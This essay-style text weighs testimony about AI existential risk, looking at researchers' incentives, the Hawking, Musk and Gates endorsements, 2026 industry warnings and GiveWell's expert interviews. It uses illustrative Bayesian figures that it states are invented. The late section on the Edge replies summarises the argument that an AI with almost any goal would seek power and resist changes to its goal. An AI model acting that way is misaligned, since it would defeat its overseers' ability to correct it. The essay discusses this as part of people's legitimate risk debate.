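One argument against relying on the researchers' testimony was that they had a financial reason to play down the risk. Their employers and funders paid them to make AI more capable, and a frightened public might have demanded cuts or regulation. Older researchers also remembered the "AI winters" of the 1970s and 1980s, when funders lost patience with extravagant promises and withdrew, which gave them reason to dislike dramatic talk of superhuman machines, whether hopeful or fearful. Such talk was also embarrassing because it made serious engineering sound like a *Terminator* film. Finally, few people want to believe that their life's work could do terrible harm.

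The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who works on AI safety, was writing about "AI risk deniers" as early as 2015. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), he divides sceptics into six classes: people with no training in AI safety, AI researchers who know other parts of the field, professional debunkers, people who haven't read the literature, people who have heard only weak versions of the arguments, and people with a conflict of interest or a bias. He compares those with a conflict of interest to tobacco companies that called cigarettes safe. One of the sceptics' objections he lists, which he calls "Keep it Quiet", is that discussing AI risk in public could lead to regulation, loss of funding for researchers and another AI winter.

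Yampolskiy's classification leaves out people who know the arguments, have nothing to lose and still find them weak. He thinks it is difficult for a smart person to study the best literature and remain unconvinced. But the superforecasters, most of whom had no career in AI to protect, remained largely unconvinced after four months of hearing the case.

There is little evidence that incentives distorted what researchers said. The most direct example in Yampolskiy's survey concerns a paper on deliberately malicious AI. Some senior researchers contacted the people who wrote it because they worried it might hurt AI funding. So at least a few researchers considered the financial cost of discussing danger openly, but the example doesn't show how common that concern was or that anyone lied.

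A panel the AAAI convened in 2009 is harder to interpret. Its members were sceptical that people would lose control of intelligent machines on a large scale, and they recommended telling the public how unlikely "radical outcomes" were and educating people about "the promise of AI". This looks like public relations to a critic, but a panel that had honestly concluded the fears were groundless would have recommended much the same.

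Stuart Russell saw "a kind of denialism" among colleagues who tried to build human-level AI but, when he raised the dangers, said that nobody would succeed. He compared them to a bus driver who heads for a cliff and promises the passengers that the bus will run out of petrol. His complaint is fair about anyone who promises funders success but tells critics that the work will fail. But plenty of scientists work towards goals they don't expect to reach, so a researcher can sincerely try to build human-level AI while doubting that anyone will succeed.

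Better evidence would come from grouping similar researchers by who paid them and comparing their conclusions, as in the comparison of cancer-drug studies that Goldman cites. By 2015, nobody had done this for opinions on AI risk.

### Reasons to play it up

A MIRI researcher who decided that AI risk was imaginary would have had to find another job. Yampolskiy's classification omits this conflict of interest because it covers only sceptics. But MIRI was tiny, and a good mathematician could probably have earned more at a technology company. So money is a poor explanation for why people took up the cause, though it may help explain why they stuck with it.

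By 2026 far more money was involved, and critics had turned their attention to the companies. In June, OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, published papers calling for a global slowdown. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that both companies also released new flagship models and filed to sell shares to the public within the same fortnight. *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026) argued that predictions of disaster generate press and impress investors. *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) made a similar case.

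Kirsten Korosec, an editor at the technology site TechCrunch, explained how AI companies might benefit from warning about their own software in a discussion summarised in Chinese by 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026). Nobody fears losing control of a weak machine, so a company that gives such a warning is also telling investors that its software is powerful. Korosec didn't think the warnings were necessarily planned as marketing, and she accepted that many of the people who gave them were worried. Her theory is plausible, but the timing of a share sale can't confirm it. Someone would have to show that the warnings raised the companies' value, even though announcing that a product might kill customers usually lowers a company's value.

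People can also have a financial incentive to play down AI risk. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, called talk of extinction "complete nonsense", according to Direct Message News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang calls AI extinction talk 'complete nonsense'* (2026). Nvidia sells chips to AI companies, so Huang is a much clearer example of the conflict Yampolskiy describes than a university researcher was in 2015.

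### Believing and speaking

These accusations mix up a motive to say something, whether or not you believe it, with a motive to believe it. Yampolskiy accuses oil companies of denying climate change "despite knowing better", which concerns what they say. On the same page he quotes Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on not understanding it. That remark concerns belief, since the man it describes sincerely doesn't understand.

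A donor can reduce the effect of incentives on what researchers tell her by asking them in private or listening to those who have left the industry. If many AI researchers in 2016 had been hiding serious fears, Grace's survey, which reported answers without names, would have been a good opportunity to admit them. The respondents were more concerned than quotations in the press had suggested, but most still thought that work on the problem could wait. Some researchers may therefore have been reticent in public, but there is no sign that most were secretly alarmed.

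Surveying researchers privately doesn't remove the effect of a motive to believe, because people who have fooled themselves give the same answer in private. The best evidence of this motive comes from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the method behind modern AI. In *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), he admits to years of "motivated reasoning" in which he played down colleagues' warnings, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could continue work he loved. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would fix it in time.

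Bengio admits almost exactly what critics suspected in 2015, and it reflects poorly on him. But he is describing his past thinking after changing his mind, and people who do that tend to judge their former selves harshly. He changed his view after he saw from ChatGPT's release that AI was more advanced than he had assumed. An unbiased researcher might also have been unworried in 2015 and changed his mind on the same evidence.

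### Why it matters who gives the warning

Courts and historians give extra weight to statements that harm the person who makes them, and likelihood ratios show why. Suppose a donor starts with a 10 per cent probability that AI risk is serious. She guesses that 30 per cent of people who earn their living by building AI would warn of it if it were serious, and 5 per cent would do so if it were not. For people who earn their living from fear of AI, she guesses 95 and 80 per cent. This is her probability after hearing from one person, chosen at random from either group:

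| Speaker earns a living from | After a warning | After a reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Building AI | 40% | 8% |
| Fear of AI | 12% | 3% |

The figures are invented, but the pattern is general. Her estimate barely changes when people say what suits them, but it changes a lot when they say the opposite. A safety researcher who said the danger was exaggerated would therefore deserve as much attention as a worried engineer.

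All of this depends on knowing which statement serves the speaker's interests. If Korosec is right that warnings help sell AI, a warning from an AI company belongs in the bottom row of the table. A warning from someone who comes forward is also weaker evidence than one from an employee picked at random, as with the names on Alexander's list, because a few of the thousands of people at AI companies would probably quit in alarm even if there were nothing to fear.

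### What 1,171 employees signed

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 ask the US government to back an international project to work out the technology and rules that people would need if they wanted to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They say that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress might then be too fast for people to understand or control the results, and that competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone.

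The signatories don't ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune that "they don’t want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement doesn't mention extinction or give any probabilities. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 2 could sign it, and so could someone who puts it at 1 in 200, for the same reason that people buy fire insurance.

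Some signatories added comments, and their reasons varied widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and said that people must slow it down to survive. Laura Weidinger of Google wrote only that if AI turned out to be as transformative as electricity, people had better be deliberate about how they introduced it. It would be a mistake to count both as saying that extinction is highly probable. Etzioni made a similar mistake when he treated answers to a question about dates as judgments about danger.

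Signing didn't require much sacrifice either. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed, so most employees who added their names were not defying their bosses. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan 2026) gives the number of signatures on the day of publication, so few people can have signed because of the publicity. They may still have signed because their colleagues had. The statement is good evidence that worry about losing control of AI had become respectable inside the companies that build it. Fear of embarrassment supposedly kept researchers quiet in 2015, but by 2026 it could hardly explain why anyone at these companies stayed silent.

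### Coxon and Hubinger

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced in September 2026 that he was leaving the industry because both companies were "gambling with our lives". *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his shares there would have vested. That makes it hard to argue that he was trying to raise Anthropic's share price. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but publicly accusing the company of irresponsibility was unlikely to increase their value.

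The sacrifice is evidence that Coxon meant what he said, but sincere people can be wrong, and his testimony is better on some points than on others. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and he was in a good position to know because he had worked beside them. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, confirms that many former colleagues there are "terrified". Coxon was more restrained than the headlines about whether the companies had already behaved recklessly. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, but feared it would come under pressure to cut corners later. He had no more feedback from real events than anyone else about whether AI will kill everyone.

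Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on giving AI the right goals, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Hubinger's personal estimate that the chance of AI killing all humans is ">10% within the next decade". Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one.

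Hubinger's admission that the company has no plan for controlling its most ambitious product deserves more weight than the 10 per cent figure. A cynic can read the figure as an advertisement for powerful software, and Anthony Ha, another of the TechCrunch editors, observed that it had no calculation behind it that anyone could check. It is much harder to see what a company gains when a senior employee makes such an admission shortly before it sells shares. A company that only wanted to look powerful would surely add that it had everything under control. Still, the admission might help Hubinger's own team get more staff, so it isn't entirely against his interest.

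Benton, whom Hubinger used to manage, points out that Hubinger worked on these problems for almost a decade, starting long before anyone could make money from language models. So Hubinger probably didn't form the belief for money. But a person who has spent a decade on a problem has a strong motive to keep believing that it matters, just as Bengio had a motive to believe that his work was harmless.

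### Marketing, moats and true believers

Some critics think the warnings are meant to keep out competitors. In September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress at the leading companies and for outside evaluators to work inside them. Trent's *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026) answered that "existential risk" was Anthropic's marketing department and that slowing the frontier would protect the companies already there. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) accused the industry of wanting to suspend antitrust law to form a cartel. The legal issue is real, since Benton himself complains that companies could face antitrust liability for agreeing with one another to show restraint.

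Karpf (2026) makes the most careful version of this criticism in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Karpf thinks Amodei believes what he says, but objects that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, for instance by requiring its rivals to adopt tests it already uses, and that he isn't worried enough to delay selling shares. This is a good reason for a government not to let Anthropic write the rules. But it has little bearing on whether the danger exists, because a company can profit from a bad remedy for a real problem. Going ahead with the share sale does suggest that Amodei's worry has limits. It could also mean he thinks that if Anthropic stopped alone, someone less careful would take the lead, which is what many people at these companies say.

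Selection is a more serious problem than marketing. Anthropic has a reputation for taking safety seriously, so it presumably attracts people who were already worried about AI. A donor can therefore learn little from their worry about what they found inside the company. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, describes employees of the leading companies, Anthropic's in particular, as working with "a religious energy" that distorts their judgement. Lambert, an AI researcher himself, accepts that Coxon was sincere and that a substantial group of employees share his views. He thinks many of them have become too confident about what comes next because they bet on AI early and were repeatedly right. He considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, though he takes AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological threats seriously.

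A donor can partly correct for selection by looking at researchers' changes of mind instead of their opinions. Paul Christiano had believed in the danger for years, so his continued belief isn't new evidence. But Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", and the new urgency may reflect something he has learned. Bengio's change was larger, because he moved from dismissing the worry to devoting his career to it. He wasn't yet alarmed in 2015, so nobody could have selected him then for being alarmed.

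In October 2026 Bengio called on employees who truly prioritise safety to leave the leading AI companies. He conceded that insiders have far more information than the public and can use it to do good, but argued that their safety work is not slowing a dangerous race. He also has an interest in the outcome, because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safer AI, and he told his readers that it needs people like them. He said Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work.

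If many people follow his advice, surveys of company employees will become harder to interpret. The more worried employees will have left, so a later poll could show less concern even if the danger had not changed.

### Using witnesses who have a stake

Ignoring everyone with a stake in the answer would leave hardly anyone who knows much about AI. Even independent evaluators may not stay independent. Karpf predicts that outsiders who work at a desk inside Anthropic for a fifth of an employee's pay will eventually apply for a job there. Ignoring a whole group makes sense only if its members would have said the same thing whatever they knew, as a company spokesman reading an approved statement might.

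Discounting testimony is reasonable when the speaker clearly has an interest in one conclusion, as does a chipmaker who says AI is safe or a charity that raises money by saying it isn't. A donor who does this should apply the same standard to both sides. If she discounts only the researchers who disagree with her, she will become more confident without having learned anything.

Most of the cases from 2014 to 2016 were less clear. An academic had something to lose from public fear, but could also win a grant from Musk's $10 million for safety research, and nobody could measure which mattered more. When the direction and size of an incentive are uncertain, it is hard to justify discounting a researcher's testimony by any particular amount, so it makes sense to ask for the researcher's argument.

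Huang's dismissal, "complete nonsense," gives a donor no reasoning to check, so she can only rely on his authority, which his interest in selling chips weakens. Yann LeCun also had a stake, since he led AI research at Facebook, but he offered a reason. Yampolskiy quotes him as saying that evolution gave people the drive to control resources and influence others, and that engineers have no reason to build such drives into machines. Yampolskiy replies that research indicates such drives can appear without anyone intending them. A donor can compare LeCun's argument with this reply, and his job at Facebook has no bearing on whether either is right.

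## What the endorsements of Hawking, Musk and Gates could show

Stephen Hawking did not make his living by building AI or raising money to make it safe, so nobody could attribute his 2014 warning to his salary. By then, Holden Karnofsky had been looking for years for eminent people who supported such concerns. When he interviewed Jasen Murray and others at the Singularity Institute in February 2011, he told them he knew too little about AI to give his own intuitions much weight, so he looked at how people who "ought to know better" behaved. The famous ones mostly seemed to ignore the Institute's arguments. The people he knew personally who seemed best placed to assess the arguments disagreed with them, for much the same reasons he did. Many impressive people had spoken at the Institute's conference, the Singularity Summit, but few had explicitly endorsed the Institute's mission and its ability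 to carry it out.

The staff replied that their two biggest supporters were probably Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn. Thiel had given $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 that the Institute had raised over the past year. Tallinn had spent several days looking around the San Francisco Bay Area for a good rebuttal to the Institute's ideas, found none, and became a donor. Karnofsky already knew about Thiel, but said that talking to Tallinn might push him towards changing his mind.

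### Silence as evidence

By May 2012 Karnofsky was counting the shortage of endorsements against the Institute. He reasoned roughly that if the Institute was right, humanity's survival was at stake, so capable people had good reason to care. If it also argued its case well, it would convince some of them, and a few would say so publicly. Since hardly anyone had, he concluded that its claims were probably weaker than it thought, or its staff were bad at defending them, and that either should worry a donor.

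Famous supporters were not enough to persuade Karnofsky of the Institute's arguments. He had watched Thiel and Ray Kurzweil speak at the Summit, and they seemed to him to disagree with the Institute. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, which fits badly with the belief that advanced AI will be catastrophic by default. Kurzweil seemed to think that safety depended on transparency and strong institutions, whereas the Institute put its hopes in "Friendliness theory", its research on goals that would make a very powerful AI safe. Karnofsky thought both men might support the Institute because they valued the Summit or liked ambitious technology. His views would have shifted "somewhat" if they had clearly and publicly endorsed its specific arguments.

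Karnofsky also thought that seeking endorsements would help the Institute. A company with a bad product loses customers, but a charity that works on a distant danger can be wrong for decades without finding out. Having to convince sceptical outsiders would have provided some of the missing feedback. He thought the Institute often attributed disagreement to other people's inferior rationality instead of re-examining its arguments.

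That July, Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, agreed in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012) that the Institute lacked impressive endorsements, despite three "celebrity endorsements" on its new donations page. He was more impressed that the leading AI textbook now had several pages on AI risk, which discussed the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky and of Steve Omohundro, another researcher with links to the Institute. To explain the lack of endorsements, he said that to his knowledge the Institute hadn't tried very hard to get them.

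This explanation weakens Karnofsky's inference. To take some invented numbers, suppose a donor is 50 per cent confident that the Institute has a good case. She thinks that 30 per cent of groups with a good case would lack impressive supporters, against 90 per cent of groups with a bad one. The lack of supporters then cuts her confidence to 25 per cent. If she learns that the Institute hardly asked anyone, she might change those figures to 60 and 95 per cent, and her confidence would fall only to 39 per cent. But Muehlhauser was also admitting a weakness, because you would expect people who think humanity is in danger to look hard for allies, and Karnofsky was judging the Institute's competence as well as its ideas.

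### Endorsing an idea or an organisation

Karnofsky spoke with Tallinn in May 2011. Tallinn put the probability of "us dying from an AGI disaster" in double digits. But he also said that he had limited knowledge of the Institute's research output and that its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). As someone who had programmed computers for most of his life, he vouched for the staff's intelligence and their immersion in the subject. His endorsement was therefore strong evidence for the idea and fairly good evidence for the team, but he had little to say about the research that a donation would fund. Thiel, by contrast, had funded the organisation, but as far as Karnofsky could find, he had not said on record that he shared its views.

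Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, was also on the call. He suspected that the concepts of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI would not apply at all to what happened. Although he later became famous for warning about AI, he was then unconvinced by the Institute's account of the danger.

Karnofsky accepted much of the idea before any of the celebrities spoke. In February 2011 he told the Institute he agreed that an AI with the wrong goals was an existential risk, but he doubted that the Institute's work would reduce that risk. Hawking's statement three years later that AI might be dangerous supported the part of the case that Karnofsky already believed.

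### What the three men said

Hawking's best-known early statement was *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* (2014), published in the Independent that May. The headline named only him, but he wrote the article with Stuart Russell and the MIT physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They argued that no physical law stops matter from computing better than a human brain does, and that superhuman machines could repeatedly improve their own design, an idea they credited to Irving Good, who proposed it in 1965. They wrote that creating AI would be "the biggest event in human history", and warned that it could prove to be the final one if people did not find ways to escape the dangers.

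Hawking and his co-authors complained that few people were taking AI risk seriously. They wrote that if aliens sent a message saying they would arrive in a few decades, we would hardly reply that we'd leave the lights on. They wanted more research, and named four nonprofit institutes already doing some, including MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. Later that year, according to TechRadar's *Scared of robots*, Hawking suggested that advanced AI could end the human race.

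Elon Musk warned about AI in two tweets on 3 August 2014, reproduced in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick 2014). In the first, he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In the second, he hoped that humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence (a boot loader is the small program that starts up a computer), but thought it "increasingly probable" that they were.

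That October he told an audience at MIT that "with artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon", and compared AI developers to the man in the story who is sure he can control the demon with a pentagram and holy water. He also said he was increasingly inclined to favour government oversight. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, reported that Musk had said "in no uncertain terms" that AI was the "biggest existential threat". But the longer quotation in CSER's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI* is more tentative, beginning with "If I had to guess" and ending with "it's probably that".

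Bill Gates was answering questions from the public on Reddit in January 2015 when someone asked him how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. His reply, which Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* gives in full, was only a few sentences long. He expected machines to take over many jobs first, which should be good if people managed it well, and to become intelligent enough to be a concern a few decades later. He agreed with "Elon Musk and some others" and didn't understand why some people were not concerned.

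None of these statements gives a value for *p*, the probability of catastrophe, that a donor could have used. Musk came closest, but "biggest existential threat" only ranks AI against other threats. Gates was asked a "how much" question and answered only that he was concerned.

### Where their opinions came from

The value of the three men's agreement depends on how independently they reached it. In his 2015 Reddit answer, Gates said he agreed with Musk. *Bill Gates on Reddit* (Hutt, 2016) reports that when he returned to the site in March 2016, he again expressed his view as agreement with others, this time Musk and Hawking. He may well have had his own reasons, since he had spent his career in software, but he didn't give them in the 2015 answer.

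Musk's source is clearer. Newcomb (2014), in *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*, says that Musk made his August comments after reading *Superintelligence*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over* adds that he also recommended James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*. He had some contact with the field too. According to Silicon UK, he said at MIT that he had invested in AI research to keep "an eye on what's going on". An investor can learn how fast a company's software is improving, which is useful, but he would have learned the argument about goals mostly from Bostrom and Barrat.

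Hawking's endorsement is the most likely to be independent, because his article came out before Bostrom's book. But he wrote it with Russell and Tegmark, and Moss (2014) notes that all three sat on the advisory board of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), one of the four institutes that the article praised. Musk was also an adviser by January 2015. People join such boards because they are already worried, so advising CSER doesn't prove that any of them got their opinions from it.

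CSER also had a link to the Singularity Institute through Tallinn, one of the two supporters the Institute had offered Karnofsky in 2011. Tallinn said the Institute was the first group to bring the problem to his attention. He later co-founded CSER and paid for the Puerto Rico conference that Musk attended shortly before donating $10 million (CSER 2015). The endorsements therefore came in part from people whom a supporter of the Institute had helped to bring together. A donor who had dismissed the Institute in 2012 for lack of outside support might still have thought that Hawking and Musk now supplied it.

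The endorsements of Hawking, Musk and Gates count for less than three independent opinions would. Gates's short answer adds little to Musk's endorsement. Musk was a capable reader who found Bostrom convincing, although his tweets don't show whether he looked for flaws, as Tallinn had. Hawking offered a physicist's judgement that nothing in physics rules out such machines.

### Russell's name on the article

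Ramez Naam correctly objected that Hawking was not an AI researcher, but the objection did not apply to Russell, who co-wrote both the Independent article and the field's standard textbook. The article was therefore not only the opinion of outsiders. The open letter that followed the Puerto Rico conference brought together an even broader mix of outsiders and AI researchers. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) lists Hawking and Musk among the signatories, along with Russell, all three founders of DeepMind, and Thomas Dietterich, then president of the AAAI, who years later refused to fill in the AI Impacts survey.

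Russell's involvement makes the article better evidence but makes Hawking's signature less important. A donor who trusted the article because one of its writers understood AI could have relied on Russell alone, since his opinion would have been the same without Hawking's support. Russell was not a new source in 2014 either, because Muehlhauser had cited his textbook two years earlier.

The reports on Gates erred in the other direction, exaggerating the gap between outsiders and experts. The Week's *Bill Gates* contrasted his worry with a statement a few days earlier by Eric Horvitz, a senior figure at Microsoft's research division, that he "fundamentally" did not believe AI presented great risks. Yet Horvitz had signed the open letter that same month. He and Gates may have disagreed about the size of the danger, but Horvitz was willing to support research on making AI safe.

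### Why bold people become famous

A sceptic could object that fame is a poor sign of good judgement. An entrepreneur can be wrong about nine unlikely ventures and still become a billionaire if the tenth succeeds, so his wealth may show that he is good at spotting large possibilities, but not that his probabilities are accurate. Reporters then choose the most striking remarks of the best-known people. Musk's phrase "summoning the demon" was repeated much more widely than his qualifier "if I had to guess", and the headline of an article by four people named only Hawking.

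The number of celebrities who could have warned about AI also matters. Suppose 1,000 scientists and entrepreneurs are famous enough to make news by doing so, and each independently has a 1 in 50 chance of giving a warning if the danger is real and a 1 in 200 chance if it isn't. Without a real danger, you would still expect five warnings, and the chance of at least three would be about 88 per cent. With a real danger, at least three would be practically certain. Learning that at least three celebrities have warned of AI therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.14, and a donor who initially put the probability of real danger at 10 per cent would raise it to just over 11 per cent.

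If she had instead picked one of the 1,000 at random and found that person worried, the ratio would have been 4. The figures are made up, but they show why the press is a bad way to sample the opinions of eminent people, since hardly any newspaper would report that a Nobel laureate in chemistry had no particular view about superintelligence.

The three men's opinions still have some value despite this objection. Gates and Musk had both made money by judging what technology would soon be able to do, and that skill is relevant to whether very capable AI is possible. It is less relevant to whether such AI would have dangerous goals, a question outside their expertise.

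### Respectability and truth

Endorsements from Hawking, Musk and Gates did a great deal for the legitimacy of AI risk, making it easier for people to discuss it, study it or fund research on it without damaging their reputations. They could add only a little evidence that the risk was real. Mainly, they showed that some very able people had considered the argument and not found an obvious mistake in it, which would be less likely if the argument were wrong.

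Legitimacy can still affect what a donor should believe if she had previously discounted the idea for lacking it. Suppose the arguments alone led her to give the idea a 10 per cent probability, but she cut this to 2 per cent because, as people told Scott Alexander around 2007, only "random Internet crackpots" took them seriously. Hawking's article removes most of her reason for the cut, so she should go most of the way back to 10 per cent. She would need a better argument or a better-informed endorser to go above that.

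The endorsements did even less to address Karnofsky's original doubts. He had wanted statements supporting the Institute's specific arguments and the importance of Friendliness theory. Hawking and his co-authors mentioned MIRI, as the Institute was by then called, but only in a list. Musk did not mention it in his tweets, nor did Gates in his answer. Someone could believe everything the three men said and still think, as Karnofsky had, that MIRI was the wrong place to send money.

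Endorsements are more useful as a reason to look into something. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) begins with Musk's and Hawking's comments and Bostrom's book, then turns immediately to a survey of leading AI scientists to answer whether people should worry. That order was sensible, although the survey had its own problems.

### What Musk's money changed

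Musk's $10 million had a larger practical effect than anything he said. The Future of Life Institute ran the grant programme it funded, and CSER expected most of the money to go to technical AI research and the rest to related work in fields such as economics, law and ethics. By July 2015, 37 research groups had won shares of about $7 million, and Fortune (2015) lists the Open Philanthropy Project as a partner in the grants. The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* reports that Tegmark, the institute's president, said the real danger of the "Terminator scenario" was that it distracted people from the issues these teams would study.

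Politicians noticed the famous names as well. In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2018) traces the effect of such warnings on government policy documents in the EU, Britain and the United States between 2014 and 2018, and complains of an "overall absence of experts in these debates". In a talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos describes Hawking and Musk as having "little to no AI programming knowledge". The complaint about absent experts seems too strong for the Independent article and the open letter, which involved some of the best-known researchers in the field. It is more plausible for press coverage, where Hawking's name tended to overshadow Russell's.

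None of this influence is evidence that AI is dangerous. Musk would have given the same $10 million if Bostrom's argument had contained a serious flaw that Musk had missed. The gift was good news for researchers who wanted to work on AI safety, and it gave other donors a reason to reconsider how much difference their own money would make, but it did not change what probability of catastrophe those donors should have started from.

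People can also easily count the same opinion several times. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) reports that when Musk announced the gift, he said, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", and explained that he agreed with them. Musk was therefore relying on the experts while other people were citing him. His money then paid more researchers to study AI safety. A donor who took the growing field's size a year later as fresh confirmation would partly have been counting the effect of Musk's own donation.

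Influence doesn't always serve the purpose of the person who has it, either. Musk may have been right about the danger of AI in 2014 and still have made it worse. He also gave about $38 million to OpenAI in its early days as a nonprofit, and in 2023 he founded a competitor, xAI (Legum, 2026, *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*). In July 2026 he said he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's dominance of AI, but that its creation had unintentionally sped up the race he hoped to slow (The News International, 2026, *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI*).

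That same month, Musk's advice about AI was to "enjoy the ride", according to The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026). The remark expresses an attitude and does not withdraw his earlier warning. But a donor who had started worrying because Musk was worried would now have to decide whether to relax because Musk had. A donor persuaded by Bostrom's reasons could instead check whether any of those reasons had changed.

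## Asking experts for objections instead of votes

A donor who has read Bostrom can follow his argument without knowing enough about AI to see what might be wrong with it. She can make up for this by asking specialists for their best objections and judging those objections herself. She still relies on the specialists to think of objections she would have missed, but she reaches her own conclusion. The number of critics and their fame matter little, since one researcher who finds a real flaw in Bostrom's argument is more useful to her than a hundred who call it silly without saying why.

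GiveWell tried asking experts for objections instead of votes in 2014 and 2015. Karnofsky had demanded endorsements in 2012 because he guessed that computer scientists had strong objections they weren't bothering to publish. GiveWell therefore began by asking why computer scientists had hardly engaged with the arguments, and looked for their objections.

### Three conversations in 2014

In February 2014 GiveWell spoke to Tom Mitchell, who chaired the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Mitchell thought advanced AI was probably not a significant concern for the next 20 to 40 years, and a less serious one than computer viruses or privacy (GiveWell, *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014*, 2014). He said people have clear incentives to write harmful viruses, but researchers have few to build an AI that threatens society. He could imagine a threat arising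 by accident in the very long run, and thought the question deserved "at least a little bit" of attention.

A layperson can judge this objection. It is a good answer to the fear that researchers will build a dangerous machine on purpose, but the factory owner in Bostrom's story only wants paperclips and has every incentive to build the machine that turns out to be dangerous. Mitchell's remark about accidents comes closer to Bostrom's worry, though he was disputing the timing more than the possibility.

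Thomas Dietterich gave more technical reasons. GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014) records that he saw no evidence that a runaway chain reaction of self-improvement was likely, partly because learning systems run out of memory. CALO, a digital assistant he had worked on, filled its disks after about a week. He also saw little economic incentive to automate tasks that people already do well. Stuart Russell had said nearly the opposite about incentives in GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), estimating that even marginal improvements to AI algorithms could be worth billions of dollars.

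Collecting experts' reasons lets people check them later. By 2025, a startup founder was telling Field and colleagues that the leading AI companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year", so Russell was more accurate about the incentives. If GiveWell had recorded only that two of the three professors were fairly relaxed, nobody could now tell that one of their reasons had turned out to be wrong.

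Russell also said his colleagues lacked interest because the subject sounded like science fiction, they took warnings as attacks on their field, they had more immediate work to do, and they had no rigorous framework for studying the question. None of these reasons is an objection to the argument. But Russell was already worried, and worried people tend to find such explanations for why others are not. Dietterich, who was less worried, gave him some support by doubting that AI researchers were well suited to judging safety. He said the developers of jet propulsion may not have been the best people to predict whether it would break speed records or power bombers.

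### The replies on Edge

In November 2014 the website Edge published *The Myth Of AI*, an essay by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, and invited replies of up to 500 words. Lanier (2014) argued that the fear of AI was a kind of religion that distracted people from practical problems. He wrote that if somebody makes cheap killer drones, it hardly matters whether terrorists or an AI sends them out, because the drones do the harm.

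Eighteen people replied. The physicist Lee Smolin complained that worried people seemed to offer only "a prediction based on Moore's law", the observation that computer chips improve exponentially. The psychologist Steven Pinker thought such people were projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto machines, which would have no reason to want power. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, doubted that an AI would gain anything by making itself impossible to alter.

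Luke Muehlhauser answered all three in MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014). He said that he and Bostrom expected human-level AI later than the most-cited AI scientists did, and that neither relied on Moore's law. The worry was that an AI with almost any goal would find power useful, whatever its temperament, and would resist changes to its goal because they would make the original goal less likely to be achieved. Pinker and Kelly gave no good answer to this in their replies on Edge, though they might have had one.

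In its August 2015 report, GiveWell called the Edge discussion "broadly representative" of the arguments it had seen against taking AI risk seriously, and found those arguments "largely unconvincing". It agreed with Russell, one of the 18, that many critics had ignored the better arguments for concern and attacked weaker ones, such as stories about conscious machines with hostile feelings.

That judgement of the replies seems right. It is much less clear that the replies were a good place to look for the best objections. The 18 participants included a geneticist, several physicists and an economist, but Russell and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were the only prominent AI researchers. Bostrom's book had been out for about two months, and Muehlhauser suspected that some of the participants hadn't had time to read it.

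A failed search is informative only if it would probably have succeeded had there been something to find. If *q* is the probability that a strong objection exists and *s* is the chance that the search would uncover it, the probability that one exists after the search has failed is

*q*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *qs*)

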